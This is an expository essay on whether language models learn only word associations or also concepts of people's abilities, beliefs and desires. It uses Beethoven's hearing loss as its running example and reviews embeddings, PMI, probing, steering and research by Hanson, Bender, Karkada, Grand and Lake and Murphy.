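# Do language models learn word associations or concepts of people?

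## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which shows, among other things, which words tend to occur together. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from this training. It may learn only a very large number of word associations, which it recombines when someone asks it a question. It may also learn concepts of the people the texts describe, including a given person's abilities, beliefs and desires. If it learns both, the concepts may still be harder to learn than the associations. The dispute is about what models represent and what they can do with those representations, not about whether they are conscious.

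### Beethoven in 1801

In the summer of 1801 Ludwig van Beethoven was thirty, successful, and losing his hearing. On 29 June he wrote about it to Franz Gerhard Wegeler, a doctor and childhood friend. (Beethoven-Haus Bonn's catalogue entry for the manuscript, *Brief an Franz Gerhard Wegeler in Bonn, Wien, 29. Juni 1801*, dates the letter to 1801, though an old English edition prints 1800.) Beethoven wrote that his hearing had been getting worse for three years. In the theatre he had to lean right up against the orchestra to understand the actors. When someone spoke quietly he heard the tones but not the words, and he could not bear it if anyone shouted. For nearly two years he had avoided "all society, because I find it impossible to say to people, I am deaf!" He wondered what his enemies would make of it, and he begged Wegeler to tell nobody, not even the woman Wegeler later married.

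In October 1802 he returned to the subject in the Heiligenstadt Testament, a letter to his brothers that he apparently never sent. He wrote that he would gladly have mingled with people, but he could not ask them to speak louder because that meant admitting a weakness in the one sense a musician ought to have in perfection.

In almost any collection of writing about Beethoven, his name appears near "music", "concert" and "deaf". Many texts discuss his deafness. Thomas, Dazert and colleagues (2020), in *Aetiology of Ludwig van Beethoven's hearing impairment*, found 48 medical publications from a single century on the cause of his hearing loss. A program that only counted neighbouring words could easily link his name to deafness. But that link does little to settle whether he could follow a quiet conversation, because the answer depends on the year.

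Beethoven could almost certainly follow a quiet conversation in 1795, before his hearing loss began. Thomas and colleagues date the onset to 1796, which fits the "six years" of the Heiligenstadt Testament, while the "three years" in his letter to Wegeler point to about 1798. In 1801 he could hear quiet speech but not make out the words. From 1818 he used blank books in which visitors wrote their side of a conversation while he answered aloud. By 1824 he could not follow quiet speech at all, though scholars still disagree about how much hearing he had left. Krasting, in *"Buzzing and ringing day and night"*, an essay for the Berlin Philharmonic, writes that it had gone completely by then. The musicologist Ted Albrecht, who is translating the conversation books into English, disagrees. According to WKSU's *A Kent State Musicologist Discovers the Truth About Beethoven's Deafness* (2020), he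 has found dozens of clues that some hearing remained, including an Englishman's remark in 1825 that Beethoven could still hear a little if someone shouted into his left ear.

A harder question is why Beethoven would have stayed away from a dinner in 1801. (His letter is about society in general, but a dinner is a fair example.) He heard badly and dreaded being thought deaf. At a dinner he would either miss what people said and be found out, or ask them to repeat it and give himself away. Neither reason would be enough alone, because a man who only heard badly could ask his neighbour to speak up, and a man who heard well would have no deafness to hide. The answer therefore depends on both his ability to hear and his desire to hide his deafness, and the word "deaf" covers at most half of the ability.

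### How a language model learns

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain language model training using a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used around 1950. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it from left to right, learning the right answer after each mistake. A language model likewise predicts a passage one "token" at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the opening "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

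The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word was "all", the penalty is about 0.82; if it was "that", about 2.53. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the true token slightly more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens in this way. Developers usually add later stages that train the model to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer, and work through problems with checkable solutions. During the first stage, though, the model receives only the text and these corrections, and nobody tells it who Beethoven was or marks a sentence as being about his ears.

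Jurafsky and Martin hold that a model acquires knowledge of language, concepts and the world solely by learning to predict words. Some of their examples are weaker evidence for concepts than they may look. A model that completes "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" may have learned that roses are a kind of flower, or only that these words tend to appear together. The correct completion is consistent with both explanations, and much of the dispute over concepts of people is likewise about whether a model's output reflects a concept or only word associations.

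*Co-occurrence* is how often two words appear near each other in a body of text, say within five words. Researchers usually correct the raw counts for how common each word is. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, and J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." A reader who has never met "difficult", but sees it in the same contexts as "hard", such as beside "decision" and "steep hill", can guess that the two words mean much the same.

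A *static word embedding* applies this idea by giving each word a list of numbers, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how a small network can learn these lists by predicting a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours. Adding the list for "woman" to the list for "king" and subtracting the list for "man" gives a list close to the one for "queen". But averaging the lists in a phrase ignores word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" come out identical. Each word also has only one list, so "bank" has the same list whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, and "Beethoven" has the same list whether the sentence is about the man in 1795, 1801 or 1824.

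Current language models start from such a list for each token. Their network design, the transformer, then recomputes the token's numbers layer by layer, using a mechanism called self-attention to weigh how much each earlier token matters. The numbers produced while the model processes a particular text are its *activations*. The name starts with the same list in "In 1795 Beethoven" and "In 1824 Beethoven", but its activations can differ because a different year precedes it. The model can therefore represent Beethoven at a particular date, though this doesn't show whether it has connected the date with his hearing.

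### Reading the activations and changing them

Researchers look for information in a model's activations by training a simple predictor called a *probe*. Suppose they want to know whether the activations contain people's years of death. They run the model on the names of many historical people, record the activations, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict the year. Then they test the formula on people they left out of the fitting. If its predictions are close, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

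However, a probe may read a date from numbers that play no part in the model's answer. The lecture slides of the course CS221M illustrate this problem with the example of a professor who wants more students to pass the final exam. The number of assignments students hand in and their average grade can predict who will pass, but making everyone hand in more assignments would not necessarily raise the pass rate.

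*Steering* addresses that gap by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One simple method takes the average activations over texts that have some property, subtracts the average over texts that lack it, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it processes a new text. For example, the experimenter could do this with "hard of hearing" while the model answers questions about a sociable man. If the model now predicts that he will turn down a dinner, but its answer about his birthplace stays the same, then it probably uses something like the man's hearing to work out what he will do. If every answer about him changes or becomes nonsense, the experimenter has learned much less.

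### What a concept of a person lets one do

A *person concept* is a representation of one individual's abilities, beliefs and desires that can be used to answer new questions about that individual. Nobody can see a concept directly, so it helps to define it by its uses, four of which matter most.

It lets one explain conduct. Beethoven's pupil Ferdinand Ries, whom Krasting quotes, remembered that when Beethoven missed something he usually blamed his own absent-mindedness, and that one had to take care not to speak louder to him. Both habits look odd until one supplies the failing hearing and the wish to conceal it. (Companions who accepted the excuse held a false belief about him, and keeping track of such beliefs is a skill that psychologists test separately.)

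It also lets one predict what a person would do in a new situation. Suppose Beethoven had received two invitations in July 1801, one to a supper among strangers and one to an evening at the piano with Stephan von Breuning, a friend from his youth. Beethoven told another friend, Karl Amenda, that his hearing loss troubled him least when he was playing and composing and most in company. In the same letter in which he told Wegeler that he avoided all society, he also said that he and Breuning met almost every day. He would probably have declined the supper and gone to Breuning, but someone who knew only that the deaf Beethoven avoided people would predict that he declined both.

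The concept also has to change with the date. By November 1801 Beethoven was writing to Wegeler that he went out more because of a young woman he loved. In September 1825, according to WKSU, he was in high spirits among a small group gathered in the private dining room of a Vienna hotel to hear one of his new quartets. The Englishman who made the remark about the left ear talked with him there in writing. Beethoven's hearing was far worse than in 1801, but presumably he no longer wanted to hide his deafness, since he was handing round a notebook. Anyone who had learned only that worse hearing goes with less company would have predicted that he would stay away.

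Finally, a person concept supports answers to "what if" questions. If Beethoven had been a lawyer, for example, he would have had less reason to hide his deafness. He more or less said so himself when he wrote to Wegeler that deafness would be more bearable in any other profession. This makes it difficult to test a language model on him, because his letters are on the web and the answer may be in the model's training data. Millière and Buckner discuss the extreme case, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 and now called Blockhead. It answers every question sensibly because its builders stored a sensible answer to every question in advance, and most philosophers would not call it intelligent. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than retrieve stored answers, but they treat the Blockhead account as the default that evidence has to overturn.

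The same caution applies to the study of person concepts. It is better to ask a question that nobody has written an answer to. Suppose Wegeler had broken his word and all Vienna had known about Beethoven's hearing loss by August 1801. Would Beethoven still have avoided dinners? His hearing would have been no better and the shouting no easier to bear, but he would have had one less strong reason to stay at home. A person who understands the case can work that out, and can also see that the humiliation might have kept him at home anyway.

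### Three questions and three positions

People who argue about this often conflate three questions: whether the information is in the model, whether the model uses it, and whether learning it is a different kind of step from learning associations. Surveys still tend to present a single choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint without peer review, contrasts linguistic abstraction with reliance on surface-level statistical patterns. But a model could easily have both, and use one where it should use the other.

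The questions call for different evidence. A successful probe is evidence that a model contains information such as Beethoven's dates, but not that the model uses it. The model might still answer the dinner question only from the association between "deaf" and "lonely". Steering can provide evidence of use, and so can tests in which the association points to the wrong answer, as it does for the hotel dining room in 1825.

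Neither method shows how the knowledge arose. To find out, researchers have to compare models at different stages of training, or of different sizes, and see whether their grasp of what people can do and want improves in step with their word associations, lags behind them, or needs far more text. If learning concepts is a different kind of step from learning associations, what the model learns must have a different structure, and a model must be able to get very good at associations without acquiring it. The difference can't be in the training procedure, at least in the first stage, because the model guesses and is corrected in the same way from the first token to the last.

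Three positions recur in the debate. Some people think models learn which words go together in which contexts, and that their answers about people, good and bad, recombine what they learned. Others think a concept of a person is a different kind of knowledge from association and harder to acquire, so a model may learn many associations but very little of the concept. Still others think writers' aims and knowledge shape what they write, so a program cannot predict text really well without representing the people who wrote it.

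## The view that models recombine words that go together

The case for this view starts with the *distributional hypothesis*, Harris and Firth's idea that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning. According to *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, some cognitive scientists have proposed that people organise meaning this way too, so one can hold the view without thinking poorly of machines.

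A language model is trained on a vast number of sentences that contain "Beethoven", so it learns which words tend to appear near that name. On this view, those patterns are all the model can use. When someone asks why Beethoven avoided a dinner, the model produces words that commonly go with "Beethoven", "deaf" and "avoided". The answer usually reads sensibly because many people have written sensibly about him.

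### Hanson's babblers

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Better Babblers* (2017), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, treats knowing how to write as knowing how to correlate words. He divides this knowledge into orders. At the lowest order, a writer knows which words are common. At the next, she knows which word best follows a given word, then which word best follows a given pair, and so on. She chooses each word by weighing what she knows at every order. The same scheme works at larger scales, because a writer can also know what kind of sentence or chapter tends to follow a given kind. A text could therefore stay coherent for many pages and still rely on fairly simple correlations between its parts.

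Low-order correlations are easy to learn from a large collection of writing by counting. Simple statistical models can estimate somewhat higher orders, and machine learning can estimate still higher ones with enough data (Hanson had heard that it takes roughly ten million examples per category). He thought this would be enough for many games with well-defined rules and for some kinds of translation. He thought it would fall far short of human skill elsewhere, because part of what people know there is "very high order correlations" produced by deep structures of knowledge.

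His evidence came from marking essays. After eighteen years as a professor, he had concluded that the median student mostly learns low-order correlations, even when the course teaches a structure of concepts. Such a student knows which words belong to the subject, which of them tend to go together and which combinations sound positive, and this may be enough to write an essay that looks fine. But when an exam question has a different answer from the one the word associations suggest, most students usually get it wrong.

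Hanson gives no sample question, but one from introductory economics would be whether demand for coffee has gone up when a frost destroys half the crop and the price doubles. A student who has learned only that "price", "rise" and "demand" often appear together will say yes, while one who understands supply and demand will say that people want coffee as much as before, but there is less of it and they will buy less at the new price.

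This is a good test, but it needs care. A student who has seen the frost question in a textbook can pass it by association, so the examiner has to keep writing new questions. Some students who fail may understand the concept but not use it, because a familiar answer came to mind first and time was short. Hanson also reports an impression from years of marking and gives no counts. His essays make it plausible that someone can write acceptable prose on a subject with little grasp of it, but they can't show how common this is, and their evidence is about students rather than machines.

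He calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling", and he thinks people do a lot of it in polite conversation, inspirational lectures, and what public intellectuals say about quantum mechanics. He adds that babbling isn't meaningless. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements back into questions, did surprisingly well with very low-order correlations. He expected machines to babble better as statistics improved, until schools would struggle to keep weaker students from handing in what the machines wrote.

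### A difference of degree or of kind

Hanson describes both babbling and deep knowledge as correlations, but deep knowledge as correlations of a much higher order. Taken literally, this means they differ only in degree. A learner would learn pairs of words, then triples, then longer combinations, and at some point it would start to answer exam questions correctly. A learner that still babbles would not be missing some separate thing called a concept.

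The difficulty is that the number of possible combinations grows very fast as sequences get longer. A vocabulary of 25,000 words allows 625 million ordered pairs, and a few billion words of text are enough to measure many of the common ones. The same vocabulary allows about 15.6 trillion ordered triples, roughly the number of tokens in Llama 3.1's training text, and nearly ten billion trillion sequences of five words. No learner could get far beyond short sequences by counting, because almost every long one it met would be new.

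Long multiplication suggests how a learner might manage without memorizing every association. There are 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another. One could describe skill at multiplying them as a very high-order correlation between the digits of the question and the digits of the answer, and a clerk with a big enough table could look up every answer without knowing any arithmetic. A child who has learned the procedure can produce the same 810,000 answers from a page of instructions. She can also multiply four-digit numbers, which aren't in the clerk's table.

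So the order of a correlation describes an answer, while the dispute is about what produced it. Hanson's wording allows for this, since he writes that deep structures *produce* the high-order correlations. It seems best to read him as describing a difference of degree in what a person or machine writes, and a difference of kind in what it has learned. Otherwise his exam would only measure how much a student had read. But this reading makes it harder to use Hanson's argument against language models. If a compact procedure can produce high-order correlations, then a program that learns to predict them well may have learned something like that procedure, even though it was trained to predict words.

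### Stochastic parrots

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors think that the way language models are trained prevents them from learning concepts. Their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that the training data contain only the forms. Hanson's students could in principle get from associations to concepts, but on this argument a model can't do so by processing more text.

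Bender, Gebru and colleagues also explain why the output seems meaningful. People understand one another by recognising what a speaker believes and intends. Even when reading a stranger's writing, they build a partial model of who the stranger is and what he assumes his readers know. They do the same from habit with machine-made text, and so supply the coherence they find in it. According to the paper, the text itself is not based on any intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind. That last claim comes close to denying that a language model has concepts of people.

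Some of the evidence for this view comes from experiments. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, had scored very well on tests of language understanding. Researchers then removed accidental cues from the test data and showed that the models had relied on them. This was a fair criticism of those tests, but applying it to later models requires repeating the experiments on them.

The argument from form and meaning is more general and, on the question of person concepts, less convincing. Which words appear together depends partly on what they are about. "Ice" often appears near "cold" because ice is cold. Form alone can therefore carry a good deal of information about the world, and experiments are needed to find out how much of it a model extracts. The argument better supports a narrower point about reference. A program could contain an accurate map of the American states without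 any connection to Ohio itself. Whether meaning requires that connection is a serious philosophical question, but a program without it might still represent what Beethoven could hear and use that to answer questions.

Bender still defends the metaphor. She discussed its history and influence in *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview published in August 2025. In March 2026, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote an article for the Italian outlet Linkiesta titled *Imitazione statistica* ("statistical imitation"), with a subtitle presenting it as an explanation of why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so. Bender also argued the sceptical side in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI over whether chatbots understand.

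Bender went further in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to using a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. This position is harder to defend than the one in the 2021 paper. A Magic 8 ball is no more likely to link Beethoven with deafness than with sailing. A system that follows word associations will be right far more often, because the associations carry information. The best case for the recombination view depends on their carrying a lot of it.

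### Measuring how strongly two words go together

*Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. For words x and y,

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

where P(x) is the share of text windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A window is a short stretch of text, such as a dozen consecutive words.

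Suppose that in a collection of 1,000,000 windows, "Beethoven" occurs in 1,000, "deaf" in 2,000, and both together in 100. If the two words occurred independently, the probability of a window containing both would be 0.001 × 0.002, or two in a million, so we would expect 2 such windows. The observed count is 50 times higher, so the PMI is log₂(50), or about 5.6. Each additional point of PMI means that the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

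The correction for chance matters because raw counts favor common words. If "the" occurs in 900,000 windows and shares 900 of them with "Beethoven", that raw count is nine times the count for "deaf". But 900 is also the number expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂(1), which is zero. Words that occur together less often than expected by chance have a negative PMI.

A table of scores for every pair of words is enormous. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked with the 25,000 commonest words in English Wikipedia, which makes 625 million entries. A static word embedding compresses the table into one list of numbers per word. Roughly speaking, the training procedure chooses the lists so that, when one multiplies two words' lists number by number and adds up the products, the total comes as close as possible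 to the score for that pair. (Karkada and colleagues used a close relative of PMI that can't exceed 2. It divides the excess over chance by the average of the observed and expected counts, so "Beethoven" and "deaf" would get 98/51, or about 1.92.)

With 1,000 numbers per word, the lists contain 25 million numbers, too few to reproduce the table's 625 million entries exactly. The best fit keeps the patterns that run through many rows of the table and loses details specific to single pairs of words. As a result, two words that never appear together can end up with similar lists if they appear with the same other words.

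### Timelines and maps from pairs of words

Other researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and that a probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities from a model's activations. These findings look like signs that models represent the world. Karkada and colleagues asked whether how often pairs of words appear together would be enough to produce them.

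Karkada and colleagues trained static embeddings on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, counting words as neighbours up to 16 places apart and giving nearer neighbours more weight. The score for how strongly two months go together depends almost entirely on how far apart they fall in the year, so April and June score about the same as September and November. They call this "translation symmetry", because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. The score falls roughly exponentially as the gap widens, and years behave in much the same way.

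They then proved that this symmetry in the table determines the shape of the embedding. In a table of the twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The patterns that best summarise such a table are waves that run around the year, and the slowest wave, with a single peak a year, has the largest weight. It comes as a cosine and a sine. If month number m gets the two values cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m), then March is at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0), September at (0, −1) and December at (1, 0), and the twelve months form a circle in the right order. Years, unlike months, don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Faster waves have smaller weights and add ripples to the curve.

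The embeddings fitted these predictions well. The years from 1700 to 2020 fell on the predicted curve, except for kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years have unusual co-occurrence patterns. For the 48 contiguous American states, the main patterns in the embeddings varied slowly across the map, as expected if nearby states appear together more often. The researchers also trained a probe on the embeddings of 60 randomly chosen years of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries and tested it on 60 others. The probe recovered the numerical year using only a weighted sum of the waves.

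The same shapes appeared in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, as it processed phrases like "In the year 1776". Some patterns in the activations came from how names and numbers are written. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unexpectedly similar. For the states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and the researchers excluded it before drawing their map.

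This is strong evidence for the associationist side because it removes a possible objection, that a timeline inside a model must mean the model has more than a compressed table of which words go together. A language model's timeline still may not come only from word pairs, since a richer process could produce the same curve. But Karkada and colleagues cite three earlier studies which found that language models learn low-order correlations before higher-order ones, and it would be surprising if none of that early learning remained.

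### Why the circle survives without the months' own scores

If the circle came only from the months' scores with one another, removing those scores should remove the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting each month-to-month score in the table to the value that chance would give, though they describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when finding the circle because it is also a verb.) When they multiplied the new embeddings together, the results closely approximated the scores they had replaced.

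The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" goes with December more than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" go more with August. Karkada and colleagues explain this by the time of year, which they treat as a *latent variable*, a quantity that helps explain the text but need not be stated in it. In their model, each seasonal word is most common in one season and becomes rarer away from it, and once the season is fixed, the words occur independently of one another.

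A year with only two seasons is enough to see how this works. Suppose "ski" and "December" each occur at 1.5 times their average rate in winter and half their average rate in summer, while "beach" does the reverse. In winter "ski" and "December" meet 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as often as chance predicts from their average rates, and in summer 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times as often. Over the whole year that averages 1.25, so the two words have a positive PMI. "Ski" and "beach" meet 0.75 times as often as chance in both seasons, and their PMI is negative. Neither association needs any direct link between the words. With a continuous year the same averaging gives

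P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) × [1 + K(gap)]

where the gap is the distance between the two words' peak seasons and K is large for small gaps. The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues had started by assuming now follows from the season.

It also explains why the circle is so hard to destroy. Erasing the months' scores changes 144 of 625 million entries. The weight of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, so in a large vocabulary the erasure hardly matters. In a much smaller test, the researchers erased the month-to-month scores again and kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal helper words, and the circle still appeared. When the helper words were the numbers "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in no clear order. The error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of helper words, so four times as many halved it. The researchers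 cite a 2020 experiment that instead deleted every sentence containing a given pair of words from an analogy, such as "king" and "queen", and the embeddings still completed the analogy.

The whole result comes from counting pairs of words, as an associationist would say, but the best explanation of the counts involves the seasons themselves, which are not words. Compressing the counts also separated the trace of the seasons from a great many other patterns. A person's hearing might leave a similar trace. People who write about someone hard of hearing also write about ear trumpets, raised voices, lip-reading and asking others to write things down, so an embedding could well contain a direction that runs from good hearing to bad. That would be some information about an ability, obtained entirely from associations. Whether a program could use it to work out what a particular man would do at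 dinner is a separate question.

### Reading size and danger from word lists

An embedding holds more information than how similar two words are overall, but extracting it takes another step. Dolphins and alligators are about the same size, but most people consider dolphins safer. A single measure of how close the two words are can't express both facts. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) separated them by drawing a line through the embedding from "small" to "large" and measuring how far along it each animal fell. A line from "safe" to "dangerous" ordered the same animals differently.

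In an embedding with only two numbers per word, "small" might be (1, 3) and "large" might be (5, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction (4, −2). If "whale" is (6, 2), its score along this direction is 6 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 20. If "dog" is (3, 3), it scores 6, and if "mouse" is (2, 4), it scores 0. The scores rank the three animals by size without using any measurements of them.

In their preprint *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) used real embeddings with 300 numbers per word, from 42 billion tokens of web text. They defined each end of a line by three words, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences between words at opposite ends. Then they compared the results with ratings from people, 25 for each question, on 52 combinations of a category and a feature. The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.47. When two things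 were compared on a feature, the method's results matched people's judgements of which had more of it a median of 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The results varied widely. The correlation was highest for first names by gender, at 0.94. It was −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by location, so the method failed in those cases. It worked for danger in every category the researchers paired it with, but for intelligence only in some. Both measures were statistically significant in 31 of the 52 combinations.

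Two checks by Grand and colleagues suggest that the method picks up more than direct pairings such as "big whale" and "little mouse". When they used only the "more" end of each line, such as "large", the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the "less" end it fell to zero, so most of the information came from the contrast between the two ends. In the 31 successful combinations, removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation only from 0.62 to 0.50, so the result did not depend entirely on items like whales and mice.

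However, the method was judged against what people say, and the categories included mythological creatures, which have no real size. It recovers common opinion about kinds of things. It can recover that people think of a first name as female, but nothing about a particular woman with that name. Even for objects, people's knowledge seems to draw on more than which words occur together. In *You shall know an object by the company it keeps*, a statistical model that combined word co-occurrence with lists of the objects' features fitted the evidence better than a model that used either alone.

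### Whole contexts

Static embeddings thus give the recombination view a lot of support, but results about their fixed lists of numbers may be weak evidence about a transformer, which adjusts each word's numbers to the context.

The word "May" illustrates the difference. In the static embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, it sat out of place among the months because its list of associated words mixed the month with the verb. When Gemma received the word alone, May stayed out of place through all the model's layers. But when the researchers gave it "The month of the year is May", the word gradually moved into its place on the circle of months from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover this change.

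Desires are harder to capture with pairs of words than ambiguity is. Suppose half the guests at a party want company and half want to be left alone, and the host seats half of each group at a crowded table and half in a quiet corner. A guest is pleased only if he gets what he wanted. Half the guests at the crowded table are then pleased, as are half of those who wanted company, so "crowded table" and "wanted company" each go with "pleased" only as often as chance predicts. Every pair has a PMI of zero, and a table of pairs contains no information about who will be pleased. But anyone who knows both what a guest wanted and where he sat can tell with certainty. Whether an outcome satisfies a desire will often depend on a regularity like this one, which involves three things at once. A transformer, unlike a table of pairs, can combine the want and the seat before it predicts the guest's mood.

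Defenders of the recombination view can reply that a regularity linking three things in a text is still a regularity of the text. On this view, a transformer that learns that "wanted company", "crowded table" and "pleased" go together has learned a richer association. They are right that the ability to process whole contexts doesn't show that training has produced concepts of people, since a model might use that ability to remember more combinations. But if every regularity in text counts as an association, then so do long multiplication and most of what a reader has learned about Beethoven from books, and the view is compatible with any behaviour.

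To make this view definite enough to test, its defenders have to claim that models stay close to the combinations in their training text. If so, models' mistakes should lean towards words that usually go together, and models should do worse when a familiar question comes with unfamiliar facts. Changing one fact should affect only the answers that texts already link to it. Suppose someone tells a model that in a story Beethoven's hearing came back completely in 1810, then asks how visitors talked with him in 1820. If the model recombines what people have written about him, its answer should still be that they wrote in notebooks.

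## The view that concepts of people are a different and harder kind of knowledge

If a story gave Beethoven his hearing back, few human readers would say that visitors still communicated with him by writing in notebooks. Readers get this right because they know that visitors wrote things down because he couldn't hear them, so a cure removes the need for the notebooks. People who think that concepts of people are a separate kind of knowledge are referring to this understanding of causes.

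### What word meanings have to support

In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), the New York University cognitive scientists Lake and Murphy credit text-trained programs with matching human judgements of how similar two words are. An older program listed "barked", "leash" and "kennel" among the words nearest to "dog", though these are associated with dogs rather than similar in meaning. A newer static embedding, trained on 630 billion words, gave "puppy", "canine", "beagle" and "cat" instead.

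But similarity is a small part of what people do with words. In one of Lake and Murphy's examples, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception "because of Fred", and then explains that Fred is her dog. Todd understands at once. He knows that dogs need feeding and letting out, and that they don't like being left alone for long. For a person, the word "dog" leads to a concept, and the concept leads to everything else he knows about dogs. Lake and Murphy list five things that a theory of word meaning has to support, and each has a counterpart in Beethoven's case:

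1. *Describing what one sees, or understanding such a description.* In the theatre Beethoven leaned right up against the orchestra. Someone who saw this could call him hard of hearing, even if nobody had used the phrase.
2. *Choosing words to serve a desire, goal or plan.* When Beethoven missed a remark, he blamed his absent-mindedness, because he wanted to hide his deafness.
3. *Responding properly to instructions.* Beethoven begged Wegeler to tell nobody. To comply, Wegeler also had to avoid asking about his friend's ears in front of other people.
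4. *Understanding new combinations of words.* Hardly anyone has met the phrase "notebook supper". A person who knows how Beethoven's visitors talked with him can guess that the guests write down what they want to say, and that the room is quieter than at most suppers.
5. *Changing one's beliefs because of what someone says.* One sentence in the letter of 1801 gave Wegeler a new explanation for nearly two years of missed parties.

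Lake and Murphy's main complaint is that text-trained models are tied too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to the desires, goals and beliefs that people use words to express. This is partly the second item, that a model has no wishes of its own to put into words. That matters less for person concepts, since a historian can understand why Beethoven hid his deafness without wanting to hide anything herself. The fourth and fifth items are more relevant because they require a reader to combine facts and work out the consequences.

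Lake and Murphy tested both on the models they had. To test new combinations, they used 15 phrases from an earlier study in which people had judged that a property fitted the whole phrase better than either part. For example, empty stores typically lose money, although neither stores nor empty things typically do. The predictions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, matched the human judgements on 7 of the 15. In the stores example, the model gave "lose money" a higher probability after "regular stores" than after "empty stores".

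In the test of beliefs, models classified 31 animals in both a singular and a plural wording. BERT completed "squirrels are" with "mammals" but "a squirrel is a" with "bird". Its two answers disagreed for 51.6 per cent of the animals, and GPT-2's disagreed for 35.5 per cent. Checking for agreement is a better test than accuracy alone, because a model with one concept of a squirrel should give the same answer in both wordings, while a model that follows the wording may not. These scores come from small models that are now years old, but the same check would work for questions about Beethoven's hearing.

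Adding pictures to the training helps less than one might expect. Lake and Murphy showed an image recognition program photographs of frogs and other animals sheltering from rain under leaves and flowers. The program had recognised ordinary umbrellas perfectly, but for these photographs it ranked "umbrella" at a median of 181st out of its 1,000 labels. A leaf counts as an umbrella because of its purpose, which an image doesn't show directly. An image doesn't directly show people's motives either, since a photograph of a man eating alone looks the same whether he dislikes company or longs for it.

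### Beliefs and desires as causes

Many cognitive scientists think people understand one another through a causal model. In this model, roughly, what a person sees and hears shapes what they believe, and they do what they believe will get them what they want. Their abilities limit both steps, since someone who can't hear a warning won't come to believe it and someone who can't walk won't run away. Psychologists call the capacity to reason this way *theory of mind*.

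A toy version with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Suppose Beethoven accepts an invitation whenever this sum is above zero:

pleasure of the company − (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

One formula can account for Beethoven's choices on three different evenings. It takes the pleasure he expects and subtracts the chance that someone notices his deafness, multiplied by the distress this would cause him. A supper among strangers in 1801 might offer a pleasure of 3, with a 60 per cent chance that someone notices and a distress of 10 if they do. The result is 3 − 6 = −3, so he stays at home. An evening at the piano with Breuning might offer a pleasure of 4 and a 10 per cent chance that someone notices, which gives 4 − 1 = 3, so he goes. In the hotel dining room in 1825 everyone is sure to notice, but he no longer minds, so the distress is zero and he goes.

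Causes also have a direction, which a table of word pairs does not record. "Deaf" and "lonely" have the same PMI whichever word comes first. But curing a man's deafness may make him less lonely, and giving him company won't improve his hearing. A language model takes account of word order, but this is a poor guide to causes because writers often put the effect first, as in "he stayed at home because he was deaf".

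A reader can also use the same model to infer what someone wants from what he does. Suppose a host thinks Beethoven is equally likely to dislike company or to be hiding something from strangers. If either would make him decline a supper 80 per cent of the time, his refusal doesn't change those odds. Then the host hears that Beethoven spent the evening with an old friend. If a man who dislikes company would do that 20 per cent of the time, and a man with something to hide 80 per cent of the time, the probability that he is hiding something rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A host who relied on an association between "declined" and "unsociable" would have chosen the less likely explanation.

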